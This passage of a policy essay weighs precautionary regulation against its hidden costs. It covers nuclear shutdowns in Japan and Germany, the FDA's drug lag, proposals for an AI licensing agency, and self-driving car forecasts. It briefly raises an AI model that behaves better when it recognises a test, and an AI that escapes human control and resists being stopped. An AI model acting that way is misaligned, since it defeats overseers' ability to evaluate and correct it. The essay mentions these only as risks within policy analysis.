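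Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, asked whether the higher prices killed people by making them heat their homes less. They used monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities for 2007 to 2014. The government regulated the prices of each region's single electricity company, so prices followed the cost of supply rather than local demand. The increases also varied a great deal between regions. From January 2011 to the end of 2014, prices rose 33% in Hokkaido, which had drawn 44% of its electricity from reactors, and 14% in Okinawa, which had none.

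A 10% rise in price reduced household electricity use by about 3% two months later, when people had seen their bills. Cold weather raised the death rate, mainly through heart and circulatory disease. To connect the two, the economists estimated an equation that in simplified form looks like this:

log(death rate) = a × cold hours + b × log(price) + c × cold hours × log(price) + other factors

The estimate of *c* was positive, meaning that cold weather kills more people when electricity is expensive. An hour below freezing normally added about 0.028% to a city's monthly death rate, and a 10% rise in the electricity price added a further 0.01%. This comes to 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so scaling up to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths over the same period.

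For comparison, a newspaper's survey of local governments attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around the plant. Nobody had yet traced a death directly to radiation, though one projection was that it would eventually kill 130 people. Neidell and his co-authors concluded that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident had.

That conclusion depends on the scaling, because the unscaled figure of 1,280 is slightly less than the accident's total of 1,362. Scaling up assumes that the rest of Japan has the same weather as the big cities and responds to prices the same way. Temperatures between 0 and 4°C also caused deaths, but higher prices had no detectable effect on them, which is surprising if families were cutting back on heating.

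The comparison is also the wrong one for judging the shutdown, because the accident had already happened. Closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents, and the study does not estimate how many people those would have killed. The abstract of the revised version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison with the accident.

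A second study of the same shutdown attributed most of the harm to energy-saving campaigns. In response to the power shortage, the Japanese government urged people to save electricity and set different targets for different regions. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, used those differences to show that the campaigns raised mortality, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. They attribute most of the fall in electricity use to something other than price. Eco-Business' *Energy saving policies could put lives at risk as global heating intensifies* gives their estimate as 7,710 premature deaths a year, about 60% of them in summer. EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, describes all 7,710 as heat-related.

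Scaled to the whole country, Neidell's estimate is about 1,100 deaths a year, a seventh of He and Tanaka's. Both could be right, since Neidell's covers deaths from higher electricity prices in cold weather, while He and Tanaka's covers deaths from energy-saving campaigns, mostly in hot weather. But the regions that lost the most nuclear power may have had both the steepest price rises and the strictest energy-saving targets, which would make the two effects hard to separate.

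If campaigns caused most of the deaths, the government could have prevented many of them without restarting any reactors, for instance by telling old people to leave the air conditioning on.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany had planned since around 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and in 2010 its government postponed the last closures into the 2030s. After Fukushima, the government returned to the earlier date of 2022 and immediately closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors. Two more had closed by the end of 2017.

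In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the effect of the phase-out by comparing each plant's predicted hourly electricity output with and without the closures. They made these predictions using a machine-learning model trained on hourly power-plant records and data on demand, weather and fuel prices.

The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more, gas plants produced 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2. Germany was building wind and solar power rapidly at the time, but it would have built much of that anyway, and without the closures the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal.

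The economists calculated how much extra sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles each plant had emitted, and applied existing estimates of the health damage from pollution at that location. They estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year. Valued at $7.9 million each, the deaths made up $8.7 billion of a total annual cost of $12.2 billion. Most of the rest came from carbon emissions and more expensive fuel.

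As a check, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha also used readings from pollution monitors near the plants. This method put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion, equivalent to roughly 540 deaths a year. The lower figure is unsurprising, because the method counted only people within 20 kilometres of a plant and covered fewer pollutants. Their 2022 version, published under the same title, puts the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, well below the working paper's figure.

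Unlike the Japanese study, this one compares the closures with the accidents they might prevent. The working paper assumes that the reactors would otherwise have run ten years longer, so that the phase-out affects 21 years in all and costs about $250 billion. The highest estimate of the cost of Fukushima is about $750 billion. For the phase-out to break even, then, the chance of a German accident on that scale over the period would have to be about one in three:

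break-even probability = cost of the phase-out ÷ cost of an accident

The economists cite one estimate of a 50% chance, every 60 to 150 years, of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere among the world's reactors. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors. If they were of average safety, their combined chance of such an accident over 21 years was about 1% at most.

The published figures lower the break-even probability but don't change the conclusion. At €3 billion a year, it is still about one in ten. If the chance of an accident were 1%, the accident would have to cost around $7 trillion to justify the closures, about nine times the highest estimate for Fukushima. A defender of the phase-out therefore has to argue that the real probability is much higher than the historical record suggests, or that a far worse accident is possible in a densely populated country. A government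 that judged each option only by its worst outcome might close the reactors however unlikely an accident was.

The estimates take Germany's coal plants as given. The government could have closed coal plants first and reactors later, which would have avoided many of the deaths and still ended nuclear power in the country. The study is therefore strong evidence against the order of the closures, but weaker evidence against ever giving up nuclear power.

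### What people learned from the accidents

These studies support part of Wildavsky's argument. Avoiding one danger exposed people to others, and in Germany the new danger was very probably greater. Something similar seems to have happened after Three Mile Island. Neidell et al. cite a study which found that coal pollution increased and more infants died after reactors closed in the United States.

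The evidence is less favourable to trial and error. Japan and Germany used nuclear power for decades and changed course after an accident, which is how Wildavsky said societies should learn, but Germany, at least, seems to have drawn the wrong lesson.

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported phasing out nuclear power. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests why. A nuclear accident is visible, and many Germans remembered their fear after Chernobyl, but nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. Most people still did not know how many deaths coal caused, even though they had burned it for far longer than they had run reactors.

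So trial and error works only if people can see the error, contain it and recover from it, which Wildavsky's slogan leaves out. Reactor accidents are terrible, but they usually meet these conditions. Whether an AI failure would meet them is much disputed.

### Resilience for AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case much like Wildavsky's. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under human control. They argue that most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use in particular places, such as a hospital or a bank. Developers cannot foresee all those uses, so attempts to establish the risks beforehand work poorly.

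They mainly argue against what they call nonproliferation, the attempt to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Examples are licences for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such limits will not last, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. Governments would have to impose ever harsher restrictions to get the same effect.

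They also think nonproliferation creates a countervailing risk. If only a few companies may build advanced models, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product that uses it. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s partly because so many people used it. Wildavsky had the same worry about large organizations that all take the same precautions.

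Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost to restrictions on AI, just as nobody can reliably estimate the probability of catastrophe, and they do not base their case on forgone benefits. They prefer policies that would do some good, or at least no harm, if their own view of AI turned out to be wrong.

Their proposals for resilience include early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Their 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describes what resilience would mean for two dangers.

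To defend against cyberattacks, governments would pay for experts to attack the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids with AI's help and find the weak points before criminals do. Rewards for reporting flaws would cover more than technology companies' products. To defend against biological attacks, companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders better, governments would track dangerous materials, and trusted experts would look for gaps in these defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI.

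Much of this is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense, since a company that refuses to sell DNA to a terrorist prevents an attack rather than recovering from one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience, as they use the word, includes steps taken before any harm occurs. They disagree with supporters of restriction largely about whether to put the defences around the AI model or around the other things an attacker would need.

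The two approaches can also work together. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withheld its new Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking. It gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor call the programme important but insufficient. They grant that restricting access may help in the short run, but they expect open-weight models to catch up within months. If they are right, the value of a restriction depends on how much defenders accomplish in those months.

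They also admit that governments have done little to prepare. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they doubt that the US federal government is good at any of this. Ordering one company to hold back one model is much easier. This is a serious weakness in the argument, because a country that chooses resilience over restrictions but never funds it will have neither form of protection.

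### Errors that people can learn from

Computer security shows how well trial and error can work. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down some of the largest shopping and search sites. Developers responded with better browsers, faster repairs and automatic tests. Some tools for finding flaws have long outperformed unaided humans, and anyone could download them, including attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these tools helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access to their own systems.

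In this history people usually noticed the attack, survived it and could repair the damage. With AI it may be harder to notice that something has gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One reason was that the model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis. Researchers could find the mistake because hospitals know which patients had sepsis.

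Nobody keeps comparable records on the misuse of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor report a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use it, and the main database of AI incidents relies on news stories, which cover only what journalists notice. Compulsory reporting would help, but less so with a model that could recognize a test and behave better during it, because the good behaviour developers recorded would not predict what the model would do elsewhere.

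Mistakes may also be harder to contain with AI. A faulty reactor mainly threatens the region around it, while a faulty model can run in thousands of companies at once. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can often fix it for all of them at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models because they spread control and help defenders, but a developer cannot correct the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

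Whether people would survive the worst mistakes depends on how capable AI becomes. A hospital can recover from a cyberattack, but if an AI system escaped human control and could resist every attempt to stop it, people would have no chance to learn from the mistake and try again. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely. They call their account of AI's future a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A median forecast is a good guide to ordinary problems such as unemployment or faulty products, but it is little help in deciding how much to spend on preventing a rare disaster, because that decision depends mostly on the less likely outcomes.

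To some extent their own proposals allow for this. They sort resilience policies into four groups and expect three of them, including research, incident reporting and defences against known risks, to help no matter what AI turns out to be. The fourth includes open releases and more competition between developers, which they concede could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. A government could change its competition policy, but if it came to regret the release of an open-weight model, it could only restrict later releases.

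## Drug approval and the deaths caused by delay

One way to avoid regretting a release is to require proof beforehand, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. A company may not sell a new drug until it persuades the agency that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This is close to Stewart's prohibitory version of precaution, although the FDA accepts severe side effects if the disease is serious enough.

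The agency can wrongly approve a harmful drug or wrongly delay a beneficial one. Critics argue that wrongful delay kills many more people than wrongful approval, and that officials tolerate it because nobody blames them for it.

### The invisible graveyard

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay on the website FDAReview.org, uses an imaginary boy called Tommy to explain why officials are blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. If a new drug makes Tommy seriously ill, reporters film him in hospital, and viewers blame the company and the officials who approved the drug. If Tommy dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never learn that the drug existed. An official with a career to protect will worry much more about the first outcome.

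The term "invisible graveyard" for the second group of victims, those who die because a useful treatment was late and whose deaths nobody traces to the delay, seems to come from Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University. When the FDA fails to approve a good drug, he wrote in an August 2015 blog post, people die "but the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) reprinted the post as *A Deadly Caution* (2015).

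Henry Miller, a doctor who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, saw the incentive firsthand. He led the team that reviewed the first genetically engineered human insulin. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The caution did little harm, since the FDA approved the insulin in 1982, about five months after the application.

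Tabarrok argued in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021) that ordinary people also began to notice the deaths caused by regulatory delay during the Covid-19 pandemic. Even President Biden's nominee for surgeon general thought the FDA had been too conservative about home tests. While the FDA was reviewing Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, Tabarrok kept a running count of the Americans who had died since the company applied, which at one point stood at 14,696. That count is a poor measure of the deaths the delay caused, because a vaccine takes weeks to protect anyone and the first doses were scarce, so most of those people would have died anyway. The victims of the delay were people who fell ill later and would have been immune with an earlier injection, and nobody can identify them.

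The difference in blame gives officials a motive for delay, but that motive alone doesn't establish how many people die as a result. Officials also face pressure to hurry. The essay about Tommy concedes that well-organized, vocal AIDS patients made trouble for the agency. Drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that this gives the industry leverage over its regulator. Determining which pressure is stronger requires looking at what happened to the drugs.

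### Thalidomide and the drug lag

The present system grew out of a case in which delay prevented a disaster. In 1960 Frances Oldham Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide, which European doctors were prescribing for morning sickness. The drug turned out to cause severe deformities in newborns. In *The Invisible Graveyard*, an essay otherwise very hostile to the agency, Pandolfi grants that Kelsey might have saved thousands of American lives.

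Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which made companies prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. The Cato Institute notes that Vincent DeVita, a former director of the National Cancer Institute, finds this paradoxical because the trouble with thalidomide was its safety. In an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson call the law a second and bigger tragedy. They argue that it would have done little to prevent the thalidomide tragedy and has led to fewer good drugs ever since.

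The best-known evidence for that charge is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He used the pattern of earlier years to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendment, and the actual number was less than half his estimate. He also found few signs that the law had kept useless drugs off the market. But new drugs became scarcer in other countries in the same period, so the law probably caused only part of the decline.

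William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain, which had responded to thalidomide with a voluntary committee that looked mainly at safety. Between 1962 and 1971, Britain got more new drugs, often sooner. Wardell called the American delay the "drug lag". The usual example is beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not allow it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, recounts this example in Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* and cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays.

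An estimate of lives lost to delay assumes that the drug is as good as it looked at the time, and the beta blocker practolol was not. Wardell had estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it could damage patients' eyes, sometimes blinding them, and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell was still right about beta blockers as a class, since others do save lives after heart attacks.

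Defenders of the 1962 law can also point to drugs that didn't work. The Milbank Memorial Fund describes the case of Krebiozen, a worthless cancer treatment. The FDA took its promoter to court in 1965 and lost, after nearly 200 witnesses appeared over eight months with stories of miraculous recoveries. Several states legalized laetrile, an extract of apricot seeds, for dying patients even though it failed in early clinical trials.

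If someone takes apricot extract instead of a treatment that works and dies, the death certificate lists cancer as the cause. Deaths from useless drugs are as hard to trace as deaths from delay, and critics tend to leave them out. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), for instance, argues that drug disasters before 1962 were rare. The worst of them, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 107 people, far fewer than the same page attributes to delay. But this compares a count of known poisonings with an estimate of untraceable deaths. A fair comparison would also include the untraceable deaths from useless drugs.

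### A test on ten drugs

In a hypothetical case, ten new drugs are ready for sale. Four would each save 1,000 lives a year. The other six would each kill 500 people a year, and doctors would need three years to notice and get them withdrawn. A two-year test would separate the good drugs from the bad ones without error.

If the regulator requires the test, patients wait two years for the good drugs, which costs 4 × 1,000 × 2 = 8,000 lives. The bad drugs never go on sale, which saves 6 × 500 × 3 = 9,000. The test therefore saves 1,000 lives on balance. More generally, it is worth requiring if

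bad drugs × deaths a year × years until withdrawal > good drugs × lives saved a year × years of testing

The next table keeps the two-year test and varies the other numbers. Each entry is the net number of lives that the test saves.

| | Withdrawn after 1 year | Withdrawn after 3 years | Withdrawn after 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **2 good drugs, 8 bad** | 0 | +8,000 | +16,000 |
| **4 good drugs, 6 bad** | −5,000 | +1,000 | +7,000 |
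| **6 good drugs, 4 bad** | −10,000 | −6,000 | −2,000 |

The original answer depends heavily on its assumptions. It reverses if just one of the bad drugs turns out to be good, or if doctors can spot the bad ones in two and a half years. It also reverses if the two-year test catches only half of the bad drugs, because the delay still causes 8,000 deaths while the test prevents only 4,500.

In the bottom row, with six good drugs and withdrawal after three years, the test causes 12,000 deaths and prevents 6,000. A regulator blamed only for deaths caused by approved drugs would still require it.

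Suppose also that the results go unread for a year. That delay causes another 4,000 deaths and produces no new evidence. Critics of the FDA often add the time spent on trials to the time spent waiting for review, although the remedies differ. An agency can shorten the wait for review by hiring more staff, but shortening a trial usually weakens the evidence.

Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Most of these would not have killed anyone directly, and companies abandon some for commercial reasons, but the figure suggests that without trials, many useless medicines would be on the market.

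### Faster reviews and later safety problems

The US Congress passed the first Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Under this and later user fee acts, companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and the agency commits to deadlines. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two thirds of the fall to the acts, with most of that effect coming in the first five years.

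Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales to estimate how much consumers and producers gained from having the drugs sooner. They put the total at $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted to the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They compared this with the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the acts and later withdrew for safety reasons, which they estimated at no more than about 56,000 years of life lost. That upper limit favors critics who think the FDA moves too fast, because the researchers attributed every withdrawal to the acts and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

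On these figures faster review was clearly worth it. However, the years of life gained were converted from a dollar estimate rather than measured in patients. Both ends of the range imply a rate of about $100,000 per year of life, and the dollar total includes $7 billion to $11 billion of extra profit for producers. At that rate, the $7 billion to $20 billion that went to consumers alone equals 70,000 to 200,000 years of life, which is still more than the maximum loss, but only slightly at the low end.

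The 56,000 is also less of a maximum than it looks, because companies withdraw very few of the drugs that turn out to have problems. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of almost twelve years. About a third of the drugs (71) had at least one serious safety event after approval. There were 123 events in total: 61 label warnings of the FDA's most severe kind, 59 other safety announcements and 3 withdrawals. Half of the affected drugs had been on sale for more than four years before their first event.

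Four years is longer than the three in the ten-drug example, and the difference favours testing. But a new warning does not make a drug bad, and doctors kept prescribing nearly all of these medicines because the benefits still seemed greater than the risks. The study also provides little evidence that speed itself was to blame. Drugs that the agency reviewed fastest, in under 200 days, had fewer problems than the rest, perhaps because they were easy cases, while drugs it approved just before a deadline had more.

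ProPublica's *FDA Repays Industry by Rushing Risky Drugs to Market* argues that the FDA, which by then approved drugs faster than any other regulator in the world, was moving too quickly. One example is Nuplazid, a treatment for hallucinations in people with Parkinson's disease. In about two years on the market, it drew 6,800 reports of adverse events, including 887 deaths. Many of these patients were old and very ill, so the reports alone are not enough to determine how many of the deaths the drug caused.

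The other example is Uloric, a gout medicine. Its manufacturer reported that patients on Uloric were 34% more likely to die of heart disease than patients on an alternative. Doctors could not have detected this from individual cases, because heart disease is a common cause of death among people with gout. The risk was found in a large trial, and a later European trial found no extra deaths. Unlike Tommy's parents, the families of any patients Uloric killed would not know that the drug was the cause, so these deaths would be as hard to see as those caused by delay. This weakens the claim, made by both Tabarrok and the FDAReview essay, that wrongful approvals correct themselves while wrongful delays do not, because wrongful approvals are corrected quickly only when the harm is dramatic.

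### A different standard for each disease

User fees changed how fast the FDA reviews evidence. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used a model to try to answer the separate question of whether the agency demands too much evidence. By convention, a drug passes a trial if an ineffective drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing as well. Regulators use the same threshold for mild and fatal illnesses. For 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated the threshold and trial size that would do patients the least expected harm.

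In words, their model is as follows.

harm if the drug is useless = side effects per patient × (patients given it in the trial + chance of approval × all patients)

harm if the drug works = severity of the disease × all patients × (chance of rejection + cost of the wait for the trial)

They gave the two cases equal weight, in effect assuming that half of the drugs in such trials work. Severity runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, cirrhosis of the liver 0.49 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of a typical bad treatment scored 0.07. If a disease is much worse than the side effects, rejecting a good drug does more harm than approving a bad one, so the best threshold is looser.

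| Disease | Severity | Best threshold (convention: 2.5%) | Patients in each half of the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The final version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

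The model in the 2015 paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo supports a lower bar for approving drugs for a few terrible diseases, but it hardly supports less testing in general. Tabarrok read the paper as proof that the FDA is far too conservative, and under the model the convention is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases. However, the five for which it is too lax include diabetes and chronic lung disease, which are so common that the five account for about three quarters of all the cases in the table. For 16 of the diseases, the best trial is also bigger than any of the three conventional designs given for comparison.

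Even there, the result depends on generous assumptions. The model counts the full severity of the disease as the harm of rejecting an effective drug, as if every effective drug were a cure, but many cancer drugs add only a few months of life. It also assumes that half of all candidate drugs work, which may be too high. If 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer were tested at a threshold of 27.9% and 50 of them worked, patients would get about 49 good drugs and 14 useless ones. If only 10 worked, patients would get 10 good drugs and 25 useless ones, with no way of telling which were which. The model would give a stricter threshold in that case, but someone has to guess the share of drugs that work before the trials begin. A BMJ blog post calls the proposed loosening for pancreatic cancer a bad idea and stresses that dying patients would be taking treatments with unproven benefits.

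Tabarrok thinks the model, if anything, understates the case for leniency. It takes the supply of drugs as given, but expensive trials discourage companies from developing them. Patients also differ in how much risk they will accept. He would prefer an FDA that publishes its findings, as a consumer magazine does, and leaves the choice to patients and doctors.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable AI models. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering letting companies release advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". But in July the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't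 Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported. In August the administration settled on a voluntary framework that asks companies to let the government preview powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Supporters of compulsory approval have continued to push for it. Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called in October for an FDA-style system. On 4 December the Future of Life Institute published a proposed law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems and would ban the most dangerous ones.

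In a reply to Hassett, Chilson argues that a drug treats one disease, while a model can help read scans, detect fraud and find weaknesses in software, so holding back a model slows progress across the whole economy. He also expects AI to speed up the search for drugs, though the drugs would still need clinical trials. The National Academies put the time from a drug's discovery to its registration at 10 to 15 years, and Chilson points out that AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months.

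Comparing years with months exaggerates the problem of delay, because most of those 10 to 15 years go into research and trials that no AI regulator has proposed to copy. But many models would be replaced before even a one-year review ended. The harm from waiting also depends on what people can use in the meantime. Someone with an untreatable disease has no alternative while a drug is under review, whereas people waiting for a new model can keep using the last one and miss only the improvements. If every model had to wait, though, users would always be behind by the length of a review, much as American patients got new drugs later than British patients in the 1960s.

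Like Wildavsky, Chilson worries that requiring approval favours big companies, here over start-ups, universities and open-source developers. Drug regulation supports this concern, and AI Now, which is far more sympathetic to regulation, agrees that the FDA's hurdles hinder competition. Voluntary rules can have the same effect if they are secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published its framework. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the companies that had read it were big, and open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Publishing the framework would solve that problem but would not reduce the cost of testing.

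He objects on legal grounds that requiring a permit for a machine that produces text may be an unconstitutional restraint on speech. He would accept voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for people who defend computer networks.

### What approval needs in order to work

Supporters and opponents both treat the FDA as a gatekeeper. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation more precisely, as mandatory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. Most of the cost and much of the benefit come from the experiments. A company that needs the regulator's consent will test more than it otherwise would, and will test in the way the regulator wants. It will also behave well over its past products, because it will soon need approval for another.

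AI Now makes a related point. Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who advised on its report, holds that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. This is a serious problem for Tabarrok's consumer magazine, because if companies could sell drugs before testing them, fewer would pay for trials and the magazine would have less evidence to report.

AI developers likewise have little reason to find out whether their products work as advertised. AI Now argues that debates about AI rules concentrate on harm and take the benefits for granted. One sepsis detection tool missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, a failure that an efficacy requirement could have caught before any hospital bought the tool. Such a requirement would also help critics of precautionary regulation, who cannot measure forgone benefits without data on how well AI products work.

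Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval workable for drugs, though they take no position on whether it is the best policy. The regulator can identify the product, which is a particular molecule, and the company behind it. Outsiders can tell when a company is developing or testing a drug. There are also established ways to measure the dangers. Regulators know, for example, that many drugs strain the liver, and have good statistics on how often and how badly.

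Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Few companies can train the most capable models, and they release new ones often, so they would have the same reason as drug companies to stay on good terms with a regulator. The product is harder to define than a drug because customers adapt a model, connect it to other software and give it new instructions. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a regulator could say where the approved product ends. A developer can also use a model internally before selling it. A rule that covered only sales would miss this, which may be why the Future of Life Institute's proposal covers use as well.

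Drugs also have more clearly defined uses than general-purpose AI models. A drug is given at a set dose for a particular disease, and researchers can compare patients who take it with patients who do not. They can run similar comparisons for an AI tool with a definite job, such as reading scans, and AI Now thinks FDA-style rules fit these tools best. With a general-purpose model, the worst harm might depend on one skilled attacker among millions of users, and no trial of ordinary size would include that person. Carpenter and Ezell write of Knightian uncertainty, in which people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. A model might also behave better because it is being tested, which a drug does not do.

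In the example of the ten drugs, a test for a general-purpose model would be like a trial that catches only some of the bad drugs, which makes a long delay hard to justify. But the delay need not be long. A four-week test that finds half of the dangerous models may be worth far more than a two-year test that finds them all.

The case for letting patients decide is also much weaker when applied to AI. Someone with pancreatic cancer who takes an unproven drug is mainly risking their own life. AI Now distinguishes the users of an AI system from its subjects, the people it is used on, such as job applicants screened by an employer's software. The subjects have not agreed to anything, and neither have the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model's help. A regulator cannot justify a looser standard for these people on the ground that desperate patients choose to take risks.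 Bystanders would also share in the benefits of AI, however, so some of their interests favor less caution.

It is also unclear whether blame would make an AI regulator too cautious. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model helped the attacker, let alone which one, so wrongful approvals could be nearly as hard to detect as wrongful delays. So far American officials have mostly worried about being blamed for holding the industry back.

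AI models vary more than medicines in how quickly they can be withdrawn, which strongly affected the result in the ten-drug example. If the developer can switch a model off within hours, and people would notice the harm quickly and could repair it, a long test before release would probably do more harm than it prevented. A regulator has much better grounds for delaying an open-weight model, or one that might do irreversible harm.

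## Self-driving cars and the cost of waiting for a safer machine

Forgone benefits are easier to count for self-driving cars than for any other AI product, because the cars can be compared with the measured death rate of human drivers. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a death rate of about 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022. That comes to nearly 43,000 deaths. If machines drive more safely than people, keeping them off the road leads to some of those deaths, much as wrongful delay does in medicine.

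### The 2017 forecast

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) of the American research organisation RAND estimated the harm from waiting for safer self-driving cars, at a time when the cars had hardly any crash record. They compared a policy that lets consumers use the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves's model depends on assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly ordinary cars will get safer, how fast people will switch to self-driving cars, how good those cars will be at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade older ones. They ran the model on 500 combinations of these assumptions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

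| | Early release | Late release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this scenario, waiting leads to about half a million more deaths, even though people adopt the safer cars faster. Over the long term, early release saved at least as many lives as waiting under every set of conditions Kalra and Groves tried, and in the short term it saved more under nearly all of them.

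Much of this follows from the assumption that the cars improve as they accumulate miles. In the early scenario, they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves conceded that waiting would do about as well if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. Their documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), explains that the model calculates outcomes from the user's guesses about how fast the cars will spread and improve, and does not predict either rate. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

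Nine years later, no company sells a car that can drive itself everywhere. Regulation can explain only part of that, because the federal guidelines of 2017 were voluntary and no federal rule since then has required near perfection. Engineers found the problem harder than the early scenario assumed.

### Waymo's record

The best data come from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the data along with its own comparison with human drivers, which uses methods from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers.

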